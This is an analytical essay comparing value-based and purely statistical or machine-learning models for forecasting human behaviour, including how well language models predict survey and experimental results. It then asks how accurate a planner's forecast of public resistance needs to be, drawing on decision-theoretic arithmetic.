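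When the researchers trained and tested the models within a single group, both machine-learning methods had smaller errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. To measure how well a model transfers to a new group, they used

normalised transfer error = error in the new group of a model fitted to the old group / smallest error any of the models makes when fitted to the new group itself

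A value of 1 means that using the old group's data did not increase the error, and a value of 2 means that it doubled the error.

| Model | Average error within a group, relative to the random forest | Normalised transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

The percentiles cover all 1,892 ways to fit on one group and test on another. Andrews and colleagues proved that if a new group resembles the 44 in the way they resemble one another, the error for that group has at least an 81% chance of falling in this range. A later version, in Wu (2026), *Computational Methods in Economics*, raises the guarantee to 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%, and leaves the ranges for prospect theory and the random forest unchanged.

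All of the models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse than the others'. The 95th percentile of the error was about $16 for prospect theory and $31 for the forest. The forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by a wide margin. Expected utility was the least accurate of the three within a group, but its bad cases were the mildest.

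### New lotteries or new people?

Wu reports two tests that suggest the random forest's poor transfer isn't caused by its flexibility, which could let it learn quirks of one group that don't apply to others.

One test used a study of 30 countries in which nearly everyone had priced the same 28 lotteries. The models were tested on new people but not on new lotteries, and the ranges of their errors in money were indistinguishable. The other test pooled the people from all 30 countries and separated the data by lottery instead. The researchers fitted each model to the answers for one lottery and predicted the answers for others, and the economic models were clearly more accurate. This test was very hard for a random forest, because a forest trained on only one lottery predicts the same price for every lottery. But the economic models still did better when the researchers trained on three or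 five lotteries.

The economic models had an advantage when the situations shifted, but little or none when only the responses shifted. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A ticket offers a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, and people in one group price it at $3. A decision tree trained on this answer predicts $3 for every ticket. Expected utility fits the answer with an exponent of about 0.58, since half of 10<sup>0.58</sup> is about 3<sup>0.58</sup>. If another group prices the same ticket at $4, both models are wrong by $1. If a new ticket instead offers a 10% chance of $20 and otherwise $10, and people price it at $11, expected utility predicts just under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the ticket can't pay less than $10.

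The researchers also looked for what predicts the size of the random forest's disadvantage. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. The forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory when they trained on one of these groups, and about 1.4 times otherwise. An authority that has always offered the same compensation would have a similar problem, because its records would not show how people respond to a larger sum.

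More varied training data helps. The random forest's range shrank considerably when the researchers trained it on three groups instead of one, although prospect theory still did better. A model trained on thousands of groups might match or beat prospect theory. Both machine-learning methods were also very different from the large neural networks of 2026.

Lotteries are also unusually favourable to economic theory. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

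completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

A completeness of 1 means that no model could predict better from the same information. Liang reviews several papers that found economic models nearly complete for simple lotteries. Decades of research went into those models, and nobody has a model of protest that is nearly as complete. However, Wu cites some evidence from public policy, a 2019 comparison by Gechter and colleagues in which economic models gave better recommendations than machine learning for cash payments to poor families in places without data.

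### Merging in front of another driver

In the lottery experiments, the people being predicted didn't react to the forecaster. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), studied a case where they do. A simulated robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. A simulated human driver is a little behind, in the left or middle lane. The robot can wait for the human to pass, or merge into the left lane in front of the human, who will then slow down to make room. Merging in front is faster, but the robot will try it only if it predicts the human will slow down.

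The researchers compared two ways of making that prediction. For the first, a goal-based model, they assumed that the driver wants to make progress, avoid collisions, stay in lane and drive smoothly, and they estimated how much each goal matters to the driver. The second was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements directly. Both began with data on the human driving alone.

The robot with the goal-based model merged in front even before it had any data on how the two cars interact. The model included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a car ahead. The network's training data had no examples of a driver reacting to anything, so it predicted no reaction, and the robot using it waited.

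Swamy and colleagues then gave both models data in which the robot drove past at a constant speed and affected the human only slightly. This data improved the robot's performance when it used the goal-based model, but not when it used the neural network. The goal-based model extrapolated from these mild reactions to the strong reaction a merge would cause.

Letting the robot gather its own data with the network didn't help either. The network predicted that merging would fail, so the robot never tried it and never saw the human slow down. The network matched the goal-based model only when the researchers gave it data from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. Similarly, a planner whose model predicts that villagers will reject any plan that moves a grave would never propose one, so it would never learn whether the prediction was right.

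This comparison heavily favoured the goal-based model, because the simulated driver had exactly the goals that the model assumed. The researchers therefore repeated it with drivers who broke the model's assumptions. Some had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and one disliked having a car in its blind spot, a preference the model didn't include. The goal-based model still did better at first and usually stayed ahead, but partly by luck. One aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged. The merge turned out well because the robot planned only a few steps ahead, and a correct forecast would have made it too cautious.

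Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well the robot drove, not how accurate its predictions were. They expect a neural network to overtake a goal-based model in most settings if it gets enough of the right data. In an earlier version of the task, the robot approached from behind to get the human to move over, and almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan. The study involved no real people, so it is best read as a demonstration of how a behaviour-only model can get stuck.

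### Routines in an unfamiliar room

Jha and colleagues found that short programs describing an agent's routines beat goal inference in a grid world. They also tested whether the programs would transfer to a new layout. Their system watched a simulated agent for 20 steps, for example while it patrolled anticlockwise. They then moved the agent to a different layout and used the same programs to predict its next ten actions. Accuracy fell, but the programs still did better than goal inference, a neural network trained to imitate behaviour, and a language model that guessed the next move directly.

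Like prospect theory, "patrol anticlockwise" transfers because it is a general rule. It applies to layouts nobody has seen, whereas a record of moves on one grid doesn't show what to do when the walls are elsewhere. But the rule doesn't describe what the agent wants. Similarly, if farmers always petition, then march, then go to court, a forecaster could apply that sequence to a new reservoir without knowing why the farmers object.

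The test of new layouts used only agents that the researchers had programmed to follow routines, which favoured a method that looks for routines. With real people, the programs matched human observers only on average, doing worse on goal-directed tasks and better on mechanical patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down".

Goal inference may also have done badly because it relied on language models that were small even in 2025. Jha and colleagues tried three, with between 8 and 16 billion parameters, and reported the best result for each rival method. Working out someone's beliefs and goals probably requires more reasoning than writing a ten-line program, so a stronger model might narrow the gap or reverse it. A stronger model might also write better programs, which the researchers suggest their own method needs.

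The programs also won in a simulated household, where language models played robots and people doing chores such as tidying toys. This result is harder to dismiss because the agents were pursuing goals and nobody had scripted their routines. But the task was only to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. The programs were much less accurate in the household when forced into a rigid list of steps, and the researchers think methods based on goals might suit such settings better. A moderate amount of structure worked best for predicting the human players.

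### A contest to predict gamblers

Forecasters can combine theory and statistics. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a contest that allowed any mixture of the two. The organisers published data on how people had chosen between pairs of gambles in 210 problems, and entrants had to predict the choices in 60 new ones. In each problem, people chose repeatedly and, after the first few rounds, saw how the gambles had turned out.

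The organisers scored entries by an "equivalent number of observations", the number of people a forecaster would have to watch before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

| Entry | Rank out of 20 | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning combined with psychological theory | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry with no machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
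| Only entry with no psychological theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The winner predicted significantly better than the entry without theory, but not significantly better than the runner-up. So the contest is stronger evidence for including theory than for adding machine learning to it. The evidence for theory is still limited, because a single entry can't establish how well statistics without theory could predict. The contest also had only 210 problems to learn from, and a shortage of data hurts flexible methods most.

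The theory in the winning entry was BEAST, for "best estimate and sampling tools". *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes it as simulating a person who estimates each gamble's average payoff, then adds the average of a few imagined outcomes and some random noise. The person may imagine outcomes according to their real odds, treat them all as equally likely, consider only whether they are gains or losses, or think of the worst. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), BEAST reproduces 14 known anomalies in how people choose and has won two international competitions.

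The winning team trained a machine-learning algorithm to combine BEAST's predictions with separate measures of the tendencies that BEAST assumes, such as avoiding regret. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either BEAST's predictions or the separate measures, the algorithm's predictions got worse. The final predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's own, so the algorithm mostly made small corrections to a good theory. All seven entries that combined theory with machine learning used BEAST or a close variant, though the organisers must have encouraged this by publishing BEAST as a starting point.

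The choice of theory matters a great deal. On choices made before people saw any results, BEAST alone was worth 15.2 observations. The better of two versions of prospect theory was worth 7.2, and a simple rule of thumb called the priority heuristic was worth only 0.6, less than asking one person. Prospect theory did well at pricing tickets for new groups, but it was much less accurate than BEAST at predicting choices between gambles.

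BEAST assumes that people want money and dislike regret, but much of its structure describes how they think through a choice. Asking gamblers about their values would not reveal that they treat unlikely outcomes as if they were as likely as the others.

The new problems in this contest came from the same range as the old ones, so it tested prediction from limited data rather than transfer to unfamiliar situations. Wu's comparison did not include hybrids, so it did not test the natural expectation that a model that mostly follows a good theory would transfer better than a model without one.

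### When the structure is wrong

Prospect theory, the driver's goals and the patrol program transferred well because each contained a rule that still held in the new situation. Only some of these rules concern what people want. These cases support the view that a forecaster needs some rule that still holds in the new situation, and that values are one source of such rules. Advocates of value models usually make a stronger claim.

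None of these tasks involved moral opposition. People pricing lottery tickets had no reason to find the money insulting, and the simulated drivers had no objection on principle to letting a car in. The closest case is the aggressive driver, who tried to stop the robot from getting ahead. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would give way, because it assumed that every driver wants to keep clear of other cars.

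A value model with a wrong assumption can do worse than a model with no theory. In the invented example of land compensation, opposition among ordinary owners falls from 60% with no offer to 40% at $50,000 and 20% at $100,000. Suppose an authority has dealt only with ordinary owners and has never offered more than $50,000. It now plans to offer $100,000 in a village where some owners are absolutists. If a value model assumes that every extra dollar reduces opposition by the same amount, it forecasts 20%. A random forest can't extrapolate beyond the offers in its data, so it forecasts about 40%.

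| Share of absolutists | Actual opposition | Error of the value model, in percentage points | Error of the random forest, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| One tenth | 27% | 7 | 13 |
| Half | 55% | 35 | 15 |
| Four fifths | 76% | 56 | 36 |

The value model is more accurate only if fewer than one owner in seven is an absolutist. Above that share, its assumption about money makes its forecast worse, and the random forest does better only because it can't extrapolate. A value model that included absolutists could be more accurate than either, given a good estimate of their share.

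## How do language models predict people, and do they use values to do it?

The models in these comparisons learned from particular sets of recorded choices. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, which describes both what people did and the reasons they gave. An article about the Río Indio might report how many farmers marched, then quote one of them on what the graves mean. A model trained to continue such articles can learn links from past behaviour to later behaviour and from values to behaviour, and nobody specifies which it should use.

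*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes language models as pattern matchers whose training text contains people's attitudes as well as their behaviour, which blurs the distinction between a behaviour-only model and a value model. On this view, they predict people by interpolating between cases they have seen, which may be good enough for widely discussed topics but could fail badly in new situations. A model that had learned how people's wants lead to their actions should do better in such situations.

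### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, then compare their answers to a question. The team asked GPT-4 how various imaginary respondents would answer after seeing each message, and used the difference between the average answers as the forecast of the message's effect. Across 476 effects, the forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the real results, matching or beating human forecasters.

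Memorisation can't explain all of GPT-4's success. Some of these experiments may have been in its training data, but the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when that data ended.

Forecasts can correlate highly with real effects and still be far off in size, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones. A planner could use such forecasts to guess which of two announcements would provoke less opposition, but not how much less. Halving every forecast would help only if the exaggeration were about the same for new topics. GPT-4's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone.

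The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. This was the closest the study came to predicting refusal, and it concerned people's intentions rather than their actions.

Field experiments are more relevant to resistance because they measure behaviour in everyday life. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tried to predict the results of 276 of them, with an accuracy of about 78% according to *The AI interviewer*. Madden reports that the predictions were weak on sensitive subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms, which suggests that forecasts of moral opposition may also be unreliable.

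Cui and colleagues used language models in place of the participants in more than 150 psychology and management experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, money might make most people more willing to accept a peace deal but make absolutists angrier. This weakness therefore affects the cases where a planner most needs help.

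### Predicting what people think now

Language models have done worse at estimating public opinion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and make especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Bickley notes that in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A planner therefore can't assume that the same groups will always be hard to predict.

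Predicting an effect may be easier than predicting an opinion because some errors cancel out. Suppose 40% of villagers oppose a plan after reading one letter and 35% after reading another. A model that predicts 60% and 55% overestimates opposition by 20 points in both cases but correctly predicts the 5-point difference between the letters. The overestimate would still mislead a planner who wants to know how many people will resist.

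Language models also seem to predict answers better when the question is familiar. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared simulated respondents with real polls. The simulation came within 2.1 percentage points on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models and combinations of models did not solve the problem. Verasight, which published the paper, surveys real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the models were interpolating from published polls.

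### How much data is a language model worth?

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure what a language model contributes by asking how much data a planner would need to do without it. They train an ordinary statistical model on more and more people until it predicts as well as the language model. The number of people it needs is the language model's equivalent sample size:

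*N*\* = the smallest *N* for which error(statistical model trained on *N* people) ≤ error(language model)

The gambling contest used a similar unit, but its benchmark was the average choice of the people observed so far. Here the benchmark is a model that can also use each person's characteristics.

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of people from a long-running American household survey and had it predict four things about each person. One description was of a married, Protestant 37-year-old man in Tennessee who worked in engineering and had one child. The table shows the lowest equivalent sample size consistent with the results at 95% confidence, measured against two kinds of statistical model.

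| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Compared with a random forest | Compared with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | Wrong for 24% of people | At least 590 people | At least 676 people |
| Drinks alcohol | Wrong for 40% | At least 41 | At least 59 |
| Hourly wage | Typically off by $12.50 | At least 17 | At least 20 |
| Smokes | Wrong for 23% | At least 1 | At least 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about smoking slightly less often than about homeownership, yet the researchers could not show that its predictions about smoking were more informative than data on one person, probably because smoking is uncommon. If 13% of people smoked, a forecaster who asked one random person and assumed everyone else was the same would be wrong only about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). Protest is also uncommon in most places, so a language model could be right about most villagers and still add no information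 beyond the base rate.

The measure would help a planner with records of thirty past cases decide whether to rely on GPT-4 or on those records. If GPT-4 predicted resistance as well as it predicted drinking, it would probably do better than a statistical model trained on the thirty cases, but if it did only as well as it did on smoking, the planner's own records might be the better guide. The equivalent sample size varied too much between outcomes for the existing results to show which would be true of resistance.

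GPT-4 is an old model, and a stronger one might be worth more data. The descriptions also included almost nothing about what people cared about, apart from their religion. Gao and colleagues explain how to apply the measure to a policy's effects, which would be closer to a planner's problem, but they report no results for that.

### Why matching known results is not enough

Researchers often check a language model against experiments with known results, then use it in situations where they have no human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check can't guarantee accurate conclusions about the new situations.

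A language model's training data may include the test cases, in which case its accuracy on them exaggerates how well it will predict new cases. Researchers rarely check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with people, in which only the study by Hewitt and colleagues both used new scenarios and compared the model's predictions with human forecasts.

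Even when the model's errors are small or average out to zero, they can also be related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose half the families in past cases had relatives in the threatened cemetery, and 60% of these families opposed its removal, compared with 40% of the others. A language model predicts 80% and 20%. It gets the overall figure of 50% right, so it passes the check. In a new village where 90% of families have relatives in the cemetery, it forecasts 74% opposition, but the true figure is 58%.

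Language models do make this kind of error. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that when a language model speaks as a member of a group, its answers are often closer to what outsiders expect of the group than to what members say.

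They recommend correcting the model with answers from real people. A simple version is

corrected estimate = average forecast for everyone + average of (answer − forecast) for the people surveyed

In the new village, the authority could survey 50 of 500 families. If 29 of the 50 are opposed and the model predicted 37, the correction is −16 percentage points, which lowers the forecast from 74% to 58%. When the model is good at telling opposed families from the rest, the result is more precise than the survey alone. But the correction requires responses to the new situation. The authority can collect villagers' opinions of a plan once they hear about it, but it can't record their behaviour until they act.

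Researchers can test a model on new situations if they first define which situations count. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did this with games in which each player's best move depends on what others do. They defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had people play them. Nobody had data on these games beforehand, so no language model could have learned the results. Because the sample was random, the accuracy they measured should apply to the other games too, though it doesn't extend to situations outside the set. Researchers can't test forecasts of resistance to unprecedented dams this way, because they can't draw a random sample of such dams.

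### Giving the model a theory or a set of values

Manning and Horton tested whether a theory of behaviour could make language models better at predicting new games. They wrote instructions based on such a theory, used people's choices in a few related games to build a varied group of simulated players, and had them play the new games. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than game theory's standard solutions, a model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think, or a language model with no special preparation. Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, which makes language models.

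The unprepared language model had neither the theory nor the data from the related games, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the theory. Such a theory can also describe how people reason about one another's moves, without describing their values. Like the gambling contest, this result supports giving a predictor some general structure more than it supports giving it values in particular.

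Sorensen and colleagues tested values more directly and found that written value profiles were generally more informative than demographics. Profiles written by a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, improved predictions in all four of the large datasets, while those written by the smaller Gemma 2 models improved them in only three.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. For political opinions, sorting people into two groups kept 51% of the useful information, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each person. Shared profiles worked much less well for moral judgements, where the data covered more than 4,000 values. A planner who sorts villagers into "traditional" and "modern" might therefore predict their votes fairly well but not their moral objections.

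People's earlier answers still predicted best. But the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, which favours a record of past answers. Someone's ratings of hate speech may be of little use in predicting how that person would react to losing a cemetery, whereas a description of what the person cares about might help, though the experiment did not test this.

Interviews are another way to tell a model about people's reasons. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 Americans in depth and used the interviews to simulate each person. The simulations were 85% as accurate at predicting people's survey answers as the people were at repeating them two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would get 68% right. According to Madden, accuracy also differed less between political and racial groups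 when the simulations used interviews than when they used only demographics. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which simulations of this kind failed to replicate the views of the people they were based on.

### From a box of apples to a film festival

If a language model predicts people from a general understanding of their wants and beliefs, it should make equivalent predictions in situations that differ only on the surface. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

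In one set of questions, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what each container held, what Jason believed it held and which fruits he liked, then asked which container he would open. They tested all 243 combinations. Under a simple model of rational choice, Jason opens the nearby box unless he thinks it contains only a fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions matched this model better than any simpler one that ignored Jason's desires, his beliefs or the effort of walking.

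The researchers then moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every fruit question has an exact film counterpart, yet GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to infer Jason's beliefs and desires from his choice. Its inferences about his beliefs were fairly similar in the two settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for desires was only 0.18. Even within one setting, the desires and beliefs it inferred from a choice did not always lead it to predict that choice.

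This is evidence against a single model of the mind that works everywhere, though the test was severe. Waiting 85 minutes for a film is not obviously equivalent to walking 50 steps, so some differences could be sensible. Under the rational model, Jason opens the nearby box in 85% of cases, so his choice is usually weak evidence of what he likes. GPT-4o may therefore have relied on different assumptions about fruit and films. The researchers deliberately did not use people's answers as the standard, so we don't know how consistent people would have been.

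Language models may also misjudge how people turn values into choices. In 2024 Liu and colleagues compared leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large record of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff more often than they do. People make a similar assumption when they interpret one another's behaviour, so the models may have learned it from what people write. A planner using a model with this bias would underestimate how many families go to court despite having almost no chance of winning. The planner might also repeat the mistake about Alice and conclude that people who do nothing don't care.

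Much stronger models, which may be more consistent and less biased, have since replaced all of these. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 newer or more varied models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on choices between a standard and a premium product. According to the theory the paper uses, someone who thinks of jam as a treat cares more about quality and less about price than someone who thinks of it as a staple.

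Every model was more likely to choose the premium product when the question presented it as a treat. To see why, the researchers varied price and quality separately in ten of the models, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Gemini, and tried five ways of presenting the purchase. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as people do, in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and presentation. In another 62%, only one of the two sensitivities changed as it does in people. Counting price and quality separately, 57% of the changes matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably produced more human behaviour.

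Sun and colleagues studied the models' own choices, and a model that chooses differently from people could still predict them well. But if its predictions had the same flaw, its forecasts for people with sacred values could be badly wrong. In the invented land compensation example, suppose a language model learns that owners who call their land sacred are more likely to oppose the plan, but assumes that money affects absolutists as it does ordinary owners. Its forecast would be exactly right before any offer, when 70% of absolutists oppose the plan. At $100,000, it would forecast 30% opposition among them, when the true figure is 90%.

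### Stated values and hidden ones

These experiments show fairly clearly that language models can use descriptions of people's values. Predictions improved when Sorensen and colleagues supplied a value profile, and GPT-4o used Jason's tastes when the question included them. A planner who interviews villagers and gives a language model a summary of what they care about has built a model of their values, though it may not be reliable.

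It is much less clear whether language models infer people's values when nobody supplies them. GPT-4 may have predicted the results of survey experiments by inferring what Americans care about, or by recalling how people reacted to similar messages. Language models can infer useful values when asked, since they wrote Sorensen and colleagues' profiles from people's answers, but that doesn't show that they do so when asked only for a prediction.

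No one has shown that the values are absent, either. GPT-4o's inconsistency is evidence against a single, general representation of what people want, but the model could have had separate, imperfect representations for fruit and for films. Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, so a record of a model's predictions can't show on its own whether the model represents values. Asking the model to explain its predictions is not much better. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which language models' explanations omitted factors that had systematically affected their answers.

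In a better test, researchers could search inside the model for a feature that responds to regard for the dead, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's forecasts of resistance change for a flooded cemetery, a demolished church and a museum that refuses to return human remains. If one change moved all three forecasts in the expected direction, the model would be using something very like a value. If it moved only the cemetery forecast, the feature might represent only how people usually react when someone moves a grave.

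## How accurate does a planner's forecast of resistance need to be?

A planner's forecast of how people will react to a plan only has to be accurate enough to show which option is best. Even a wrong forecast sometimes does that, as when a simulated robot misjudged an aggressive driver but still merged successfully.

Suppose a government is considering a public reform. Success is worth 100, and if opponents block the reform, the government loses 50. A more modest alternative that nobody would oppose is worth 40. If *p* is the chance that opponents block the reform, its expected value is

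100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*

The reform is the better choice if *p* is below 40%. An analyst who can say only that *p* is between 10% and 30% can therefore recommend the reform, which is worth between 55 and 85 in that range. Further research to narrow the range wouldn't change the decision.

Now suppose that a blocked reform would bring down the government, a loss of 1,000. The expected value becomes 100 − 1,100*p*, and the reform is better only if *p* is below about 5.5%. A forecast of 10% to 30% is still enough to decide, this time against the reform. A forecast of 2% to 15% is more precise but isn't enough, because the threshold lies inside the range.

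The same arithmetic gives the value of a better forecast. If the government thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 15%, it should choose the alternative and get 40. If it could find out which figure was right, it would choose the reform at 2%, for an expected value of 78, and the alternative at 15%. That averages 59, so finding out is worth 19. When being blocked loses only 50, finding out is worth nothing, because the government would choose the reform at either figure.

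Counting how often forecasts come true is therefore a poor way to judge them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that such a count treats all errors as equally harmful, and that a good decision can turn out badly by chance. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) shows that a poor threshold can harm decisions, as can a misspecified model. A moral commitment could lead the government to make both errors, since people defending something sacred may be more likely to block a reform and also willing to do more damage.

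### Different models, same plan

Researchers who build planning systems have made this idea precise. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the way such systems usually score a situation *s* under a plan. They add the immediate reward *r* to the value *v* of the situation *s*′ that comes next:

new score of *s* = average of [*r* + *γv*(*s*′)]

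where *γ* discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same scores for every plan and every value function the planner considers. They can disagree about everything else.

For example, suppose half the villages have a cemetery. One model might give every village a 20% chance of blocking the reform, while another gives villages with a cemetery a 40% chance and the rest no chance. If the government has to treat all villages alike, it doesn't matter which model it uses. The reform is worth −120 per village under both, so the government should choose the alternative. But suppose it can give the alternative to villages with cemeteries and the reform to the others. This mixed plan is worth 70 per village under the second model and −40 under the first, so the government needs to know which model is right.

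Grimm and colleagues proved that as a planner considers more plans and value functions, fewer models remain interchangeable, until only a perfect model is left. So a base rate may be enough for a yes-or-no decision but not for designing a policy from thousands of versions. They also showed that when a model has to be simpler than reality, the one that fits the data best may score plans incorrectly even though an equally simple model would score them correctly. So a forecaster could predict everyday complaints very well and still misjudge which plan people will block.

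Having many goals also gives the planner less freedom in how it models its environment. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved that if a system accurately estimates how well each action serves a rich enough set of goals, those estimates fit only one model of its environment. In environments that involve chance, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are possible situations. Fewer can be enough in practice, as they showed by recovering an accurate model from a simulated robot arm trained on four goals.

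Value equivalence concerns averages, which is a serious limitation when the stakes are high. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with two actions. One always returns 0, and the other returns anything from −2 to 2, with an average of 0. A model that predicts exactly 0 for both is good enough for a planner who cares only about the average. A planner who wants to avoid the worst outcomes should choose the first action, but can't tell the two apart using this model. A government willing to accept a lower average gain to reduce the risk of an uprising would have the same problem.

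Planning can also make a model's errors worse. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that a system may choose actions that look good only because its model is wrong. Suppose a government compares 20 plans, each with a 20% chance of being blocked, and its forecasts are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 forecasts will be about 11% on average. If the government picks that plan, it will underestimate the chance of being blocked by about 9 points on average.

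### High stakes exhaust the record

Suppose the government has records of 20 comparable reforms and opponents blocked none of them. If the true chance of a block were *p*, the probability of seeing no blocks in 20 cases would be (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%. The government can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 13.9%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the limit at 3/*n* for *n* cases, or 15% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had an adverse event, for *n* above 30.

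Twenty quiet cases are plenty if the threshold is 40%, but not if it is 5.5%.

| Loss if opponents block the reform | Highest acceptable chance of a block | Quiet cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 6 |
| 200 | 20% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 5.5% | 54 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 503 |

The rule of three would give 55 for the third row. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the loss, but high-stakes plans are probably rarer than others. The cases also have to be comparable and independent. Twenty villages that all stayed quiet because they feared the same governor are closer to one case than to 20.

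This test may be too strict. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that a planner should not put a worst-case limit into a calculation that calls for an average. Suppose the government's beliefs before it looked at the record were equivalent to having seen *a* blocks in *m* cases. After *n* quiet cases, its average estimate is

*a* / (*m* + *n*)

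If the government began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely, which is equivalent to having seen one block in two cases, its estimate is now 1/22, or 4.5%, and it should go ahead. If it began with the equivalent of two blocks in ten cases, its estimate is 2/30, or 6.7%, and it should not go ahead. The record is the same either way, so the decision depends on what the government believed beforehand.

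A high estimate isn't always cautious either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the false positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using Winkler and colleagues' lower, average estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%.

### Can a value model fill the gap?

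When there are no relevant past cases to draw on, knowledge of people's values could inform a planner's initial beliefs. A model of those values can identify a reason for opposition that appears in no past case.

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed a similar advantage in a 1954 book comparing expert judgement with statistics. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts his example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A statistical table with no column for broken legs still predicts 90%, while anyone who knows about the leg predicts almost zero. An analyst who learns that a road will cross a burial ground may likewise know something that a statistical forecast leaves out.

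Yet experts rarely beat statistics in practice. Recht reports a review of 136 comparisons in which statistical and other mechanical rules did clearly better in 46%, experts did clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the two were about equal in the rest. The comparisons covered questions with a few possible answers, and Recht argues that statistics win such contests almost by definition if the future resembles the past and the judges look only at average performance. The future doesn't resemble the past when a plan is unprecedented, so the evidence is weaker for such plans. Experts may still forecast them poorly, though, and a model of people's values isn't the same as an expert's intuition.

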